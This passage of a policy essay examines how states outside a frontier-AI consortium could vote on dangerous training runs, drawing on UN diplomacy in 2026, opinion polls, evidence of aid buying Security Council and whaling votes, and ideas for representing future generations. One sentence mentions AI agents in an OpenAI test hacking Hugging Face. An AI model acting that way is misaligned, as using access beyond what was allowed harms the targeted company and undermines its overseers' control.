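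### Designing the outsiders' vote

If Forethought's nine founding countries were the only members, the other 184 UN members would qualify for the outsiders' group. They could all vote, or they could choose a smaller council. Each group in the Multilateral Fund selects its seven committee members every year. Most developing countries share seats on the GEF council, and one seat represented 16 Caribbean countries. Pérez del Castillo found that 87% of the recipient countries without their own council seat were dissatisfied with sharing, and many complained that meetings were rare and information was poor.

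An outsiders' council would need a way to consult quickly, since it might have only weeks to decide. The GEF lets a representative cast each country's vote separately, so that a minority within a shared seat still counts. It also takes votes by roll call and records them. In an AI consortium, an open record would help citizens hold their governments to account, but it would also help members punish a state that voted against them or check that a state they had paid voted as agreed. A secret ballot would make such deals harder to enforce.

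Outsiders with a vote would have some power to get information, because they could refuse consent until the members showed them the safety case and test results. They would lose that power under a rule like the Seabed Authority's, under which silence counts as approval. As with Assembly approval, they would need to vote before training began and again at each threshold.

Even then, members might control the outsiders' vote. They could keep a few dependent allies formally outside the consortium, or persuade cautious states to accept a tiny ordinary share and so leave the outsiders' group. One defence is to assign states to groups by their share of investment and decision-making power, not by formal membership. Changing those definitions, or the danger thresholds, should require the same separate majority as approving a training run.

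## Whether outsider governments would vote for caution

A vote or a veto protects people outside a consortium only if their governments would use it against a dangerous training run. No government has yet cast such a vote. The closest evidence is what governments have asked for in AI diplomacy, and how they have voted in other bodies when a richer country wanted their support.

### Asking for access and asking for limits

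In February 2026, 90 countries endorsed the declaration from India's AI Impact Summit. Most of the text concerns affordable computing, training workers and spreading useful applications (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The section on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", and the word "risk" does not appear anywhere in the declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". But the US and China both endorsed the declaration and would hardly have accepted one that limited frontier training, so it is weak evidence of what other governments would choose for themselves.

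The Group of 77 (2026) set out developing countries' position more directly at the Geneva dialogue in July, though it too spoke jointly with China. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for permanent capacity-building, technology transfer and new sources of voluntary funding. It agreed that safety and human oversight were important and said countries would need concrete support to put them into practice. It did not ask for any limit on frontier systems. The South Centre also put development first in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) and asked for governance that helps share AI's benefits.

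In consultations before the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations. The co-chairs saw agreement emerging on AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the need to cooperate, but their summary in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* mentions no limits on training.

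A government that asks for computers might still vote against a dangerous training run. Nobody in Geneva asked delegates to judge one. The UN process cannot bind the US or China, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out, so delegates had good reason to ask for things they might get. Many governments have also had little practice in international AI governance. In 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records the investor and safety campaigner Jaan Tallinn saying in New Delhi that most of the world did not yet understand how great the danger was. He thought that if those countries understood it, they would have enough people and economic power to make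 the leading countries accept rules.

Some governments have since asked for more control. The call that the President of the Republic of Finland published in September urges companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and UN members to explore creating an international institution. Leaders or ministers from Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates signed it, though all five belong to the Group of 77. Sixteen of the 20 states behind the call had endorsed the New Delhi declaration seven months earlier. Their leaders may have become more worried over the summer, when AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked the company Hugging Face. Or they may see no conflict between oversight and access, since they asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access". The Paris signatories likewise want AI to be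 "widely available to all" and want common methods for assessing the risk of losing control of it, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The September signatories did not ask for a pause. Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, went further in *Statement*, welcoming the leaders' appeals and urging countries to halt the development of AI that improves itself. Even if all 20 signatories voted against a dangerous run, they would be 45 states short of stopping it in the General Assembly under the rule most favourable to outsiders. But a larger group, which Tanner and colleagues count at 35 countries including the US, backed a June statement on a pro-growth approach to AI. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, these countries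 say they want to promote entrepreneurship and innovation.

Middle powers disagree about how to respond to their weakness in AI. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) warns that countries relying on foreign frontier AI could lose access to it, while those that avoid it could fall irreversibly behind. It recommends that mid-sized economies pool their resources and build competitive frontier models, which would add another developer to the race. A paper that eva b summarises online argues instead that most middle powers should band together to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, because otherwise they can only ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty. A council of non-member states could easily include governments that favour each approach.

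### Hopes and fears in the polls

The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries in early 2025. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Concern was highest in the US and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. Americans, whose government would hold most of the votes in Forethought's project, were more worried than people in most of the surveyed countries that would have few or no votes.

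The split was even clearer in a 2024 Ipsos survey, in which about 80% of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with roughly 40% in the US, Canada and the Netherlands. Ipsos interviews people online, so its samples in poorer countries are more urban and educated than the population. But people can be hopeful about AI and still want it regulated. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 70% of people said that AI needed regulation.

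These polls don't support the assumption that outsiders are naturally more cautious than members. They don't refute it either, because none of them measured what chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for better medicine. They also all predate the incidents of 2026.

### Benefits that buy cooperation

The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) lists benefit-sharing among the ways to reduce the dangers of an AI arms race. Forethought's terms for good standing rely on the same reasoning, which is sound as far as it goes: a government that expects a share of the proceeds has less reason to build a rival system or sabotage the project.

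A payment large enough to win an outside government's cooperation may also remove its reason to object. Counting outsiders makes the consortium stricter only while B_o/L_o is below B_m/L_m, and the payment raises B_o.

A fixed grant avoids this problem, but shares in the project and a promise of early access to the next model do not, because they increase what a country gains from continuing. Cheap access to existing models has no direct effect on that gain, but the consortium could take it away. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

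### The price of a Security Council vote

Ten of the 15 seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries that serve for two years and cannot be re-elected immediately. This lets researchers compare the aid a country receives while it has a vote with what it receives before and after. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker did so in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), using data from 1946 to 2001. When a country joined the Council, its American aid rose by 59% and its UN aid by 8%.

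For a typical developing country, that meant about $16 million a year more from the US and $1 million more from the UN. In years when the Council was especially important, which Kuziemko and Werker measured by its coverage in the *New York Times*, the increases were $45 million and $8 million. Aid rose around the time of a country's election to the Council and fell back when its term ended. Neither need nor a lasting friendship with the US easily explains that timing.

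Payment can also come through international lenders over which the US has great influence. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland studied World Bank lending to 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that temporary members of the UN Security Council received more projects, though not larger loans. They later found that the International Monetary Fund attached about 30% fewer conditions to its loans when the borrower was on the Council. An AI consortium could similarly relax its terms of access, and observers might never see a payment.

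These studies measure what Council members received, not whether they changed their votes. Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele (2008) studied the General Assembly votes of 143 countries between 1973 and 2002. They found that American aid brought countries' votes closer to those of the US, particularly when it came as untied grants or general budget support. But Charles Kegley and Steven Hook had found in 1991 that the Reagan administration's open attempt to link aid to UN votes did not win it more support. It is hard to tell whether aid changes votes, partly because a new, friendlier government may both vote with the US and attract more aid without any bargain between them.

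Governments have also resisted pressure when the stakes were high. In 1990 Yemen voted against authorising force to expel Iraq from Kuwait, and the US then cut an aid programme worth about $70 million. In 2003 the US and Britain sought the Council's approval to invade Iraq and heavily lobbied six undecided temporary members (Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan). They withdrew the resolution after failing to win enough support. The invasion was prominent and many citizens of those countries opposed it, which probably made the votes much harder to buy. A vote on a training run would be equally important, but perhaps too technical to attract as much attention.

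Buying votes would cost little compared with frontier AI. If the General Assembly had to approve a run by two-thirds, and the consortium paid each of 129 states $45 million for its vote, the total would be about $5.8 billion, less than 0.6% of the $1 trillion that Forethought expects the largest run to cost. The consortium wouldn't need to pay states that already agreed with it, but inflation and the importance of the vote would raise the price.

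Votes can be cheap to buy partly because a single vote seldom decides the outcome. A government that sees a 1-in-50 chance of casting the deciding vote might rationally sell it for a fiftieth of what it expects to lose from the run. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that a buyer can pay even less by promising each voter generous compensation if that voter's support is decisive and almost nothing otherwise. Everyone then has a reason to vote as the buyer wants, so the proposal passes by a wide margin, no single vote is decisive, and the buyer pays almost nothing. The buyer has to see how each state voted for this to work, so a secret ballot would help prevent it.

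### Recruiting voters on whales

Any government can join the International Whaling Commission and cast one vote, even if its country has no coast. Membership more than doubled between 1978 and 1982, partly because opponents of whaling encouraged sympathetic states to join. In 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7 for a moratorium on commercial whaling, meeting the required three-quarters majority. Japan later recruited supporters of its own. The landlocked countries that have joined include Mongolia and Mali, which sided with Japan, and Austria and Slovakia, which sided with the opponents of whaling.

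Andrew Miller and Nives Dolšak (2007) compared Japanese aid with voting in the International Whaling Commission and found that countries receiving aid were more likely to vote with Japan. Jonathan Strand and John Tuman (2012) reached a similar conclusion. Dominica's environment minister, Atherton Martin, resigned in 2000 after his government voted with Japan against a South Pacific whale sanctuary, and said Japan had threatened to withhold aid. In 2010, *Sunday Times* reporters posing as agents of a wealthy conservationist offered aid in return for votes against whaling, and officials from several countries that supported Japan were willing to discuss it. The Commission responded in 2011 by requiring members to pay their dues by bank transfer from a government account, to make it harder for anyone else to pay for them.

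The evidence that Japan's aid buys votes on whaling is mixed. Many of Japan's supporters are island states that depend on fishing, and they may sincerely share its view that countries should be free to use marine resources. India has long been one of the largest recipients of Japanese aid and has still voted against commercial whaling. Aid seems to buy votes most easily from small governments with little at stake in the decision. Most countries would have a lot at stake in an AI scaling decision that risked a global catastrophe, but their governments might not see it that way if they thought the catastrophe unlikely.

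In 2006 the International Whaling Commission voted 33 to 32 for a declaration, backed by Japan, that the moratorium on commercial whaling was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect. Lifting the moratorium required three-quarters of the votes, or 49 out of 65, so Japan was still 16 short after years of recruiting. In 2018 it lost a vote on resuming commercial whaling by 41 to 27, and the next year it left the Commission and resumed whaling in its own waters. The three-quarters rule had made it too expensive for Japan to buy the end of the ban, but it could not keep Japan in the Commission. If members of an AI consortium could decide which outsiders had a vote, they could recruit in the same way by admitting friendly governments first.

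### Whose risk a government represents

Suppose a country has ten million people and a training run carries a 3% risk of a catastrophe that would kill 1% of them, for an expected loss of 3,000 lives. If its government sold its vote for $45 million, it would receive $15,000 per expected death. No responsible government would accept that price if its vote were certain to decide the matter. But a government might accept it if the vote would probably make no difference and the money would pay for a popular project before the next election.

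A ruler who doesn't face voters may care even less about the public's risk. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith (2010) found that countries elected to the Security Council afterwards had slower economic growth and less press freedom than comparable countries, especially if they were not democracies. Other researchers have disputed whether aid was the cause, but the finding at least casts doubt on the idea that citizens benefit when their government is paid for its vote.

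Governments can also be more cautious than their citizens' interests require. During a food crisis in 2002, Zambia refused American maize because some of it was genetically modified, even though nearly three million Zambians needed food. President Levy Mwanawasa called it poison, and his government also worried about losing exports to Europe. Scientific bodies have since found no evidence that eating approved genetically modified crops is more dangerous than eating conventional ones. Zambia's decision is probably the best counterexample to the view that poor countries will accept any technology that comes with benefits.

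### People not yet born

If everyone died, the loss would include all the people who might have lived later, and no government has to answer to them. Extending the vote from nine countries to 193 would represent more of the people alive today, but it would do very little for future people because each state has the same reason to neglect them.

Future people also differ from us in that they would gain very little from an earlier run but could lose everything if it went wrong. Someone with a serious illness today might die before a delayed medicine arrives, and could reasonably accept some risk to get it sooner. A person born in 2150 would benefit from the medicine whether AI produced it in 2030 or 2040, as long as civilisation survived. In the earlier invented example, equal weighting for members and outsiders gave a break-even risk of 1.2%. If future people stood to lose another 9,000 and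 gained nothing from speed, counting them equally would lower it to 12/10,000, or 0.12%. This argument is weaker if AI would prevent other disasters, such as pandemics, that could also cut the future short.

Politicians do mention future people. The New Delhi declaration refers to the world that "future generations will inherit", but no government at the summit had to give anything up for them. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, asked the UN dialogue to commission a note on "intergenerational reversibility". A reversibility test could be useful, because a later generation can correct a bad regulation but can't undo an extinction.

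Some countries have appointed a guardian for future generations. Israel's parliament created a commissioner in 2001 who could comment on bills and ask for time to examine them, then let the office lapse after one five-year term. Hungary's commissioner, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints and challenge environmentally harmful decisions, but a new government merged the office into a general ombudsman's after about three years. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016. Public bodies there must normally follow the commissioner's recommendations or publish their reasons for refusing, and this weaker arrangement has lasted longer. A guardian in an AI consortium would need protection from the members it annoyed, such as a fixed term and a budget they could not cut.

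### Voices without a mandate

Experts, randomly chosen citizens and campaign groups could correct some of governments' faults. The ranking in the Geneva consultations suggests that non-state groups may put more weight on safety, although people who choose to write to a UN consultation are not a fair sample of the public. These groups may also mean something different by safety. In Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), civil society groups asked for agreed "AI red lines" based on risks to human rights, democracy and social well-being. Such red lines could ban particular uses of AI without limiting the size of training runs.

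The obvious objection is that nobody elected these scientists and campaigners. A minister who votes badly may lose office, and a diplomat who ignores instructions can be recalled, but a scientist on an advisory board answers to no public. Campaign groups answer mainly to their donors, and most large donors live in rich countries. Governments could fairly complain if a foundation in California had more influence over a training run than Nigeria did.

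How serious this is depends on what the experts are asked to do. They need no mandate from voters to estimate a risk, but, like the physicists at CERN, they have no special right to decide how much of it people should bear. A consortium could give independent experts control of the published risk estimate and leave the vote to governments. Governments would then find it harder to justify approving a dangerous run in return for aid.

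Citizens chosen by lottery have a somewhat better claim to judge how much risk is acceptable. Davies (2026) argues in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that people around the world want to take part in the debate and that the UN should make use of this. Before the 2021 climate summit, the Global Assembly chose 100 people through a lottery designed to reflect the world's population. Members heard from experts, discussed the evidence online and wrote a declaration, which governments had no duty to answer. Such a panel would be hard to bribe in advance because buyers would not know who would sit on it. But the organisers choose the experts and frame the questions, and 100 people can't show that the other eight billion would have agreed with them after hearing the same evidence.

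The Global Network Initiative reports that participants at a human rights event in Geneva complained that such consultation is often symbolic and that organisers do not explain how it affects the outcome. A consortium could avoid this by letting a citizens' panel or a guardian trigger a short delay and a recorded vote with published reasons. A full veto would be much harder to defend, both because of the lack of a mandate and because a guardian who considered only future people would have grounds to refuse almost every training run, including many that could save people alive today.
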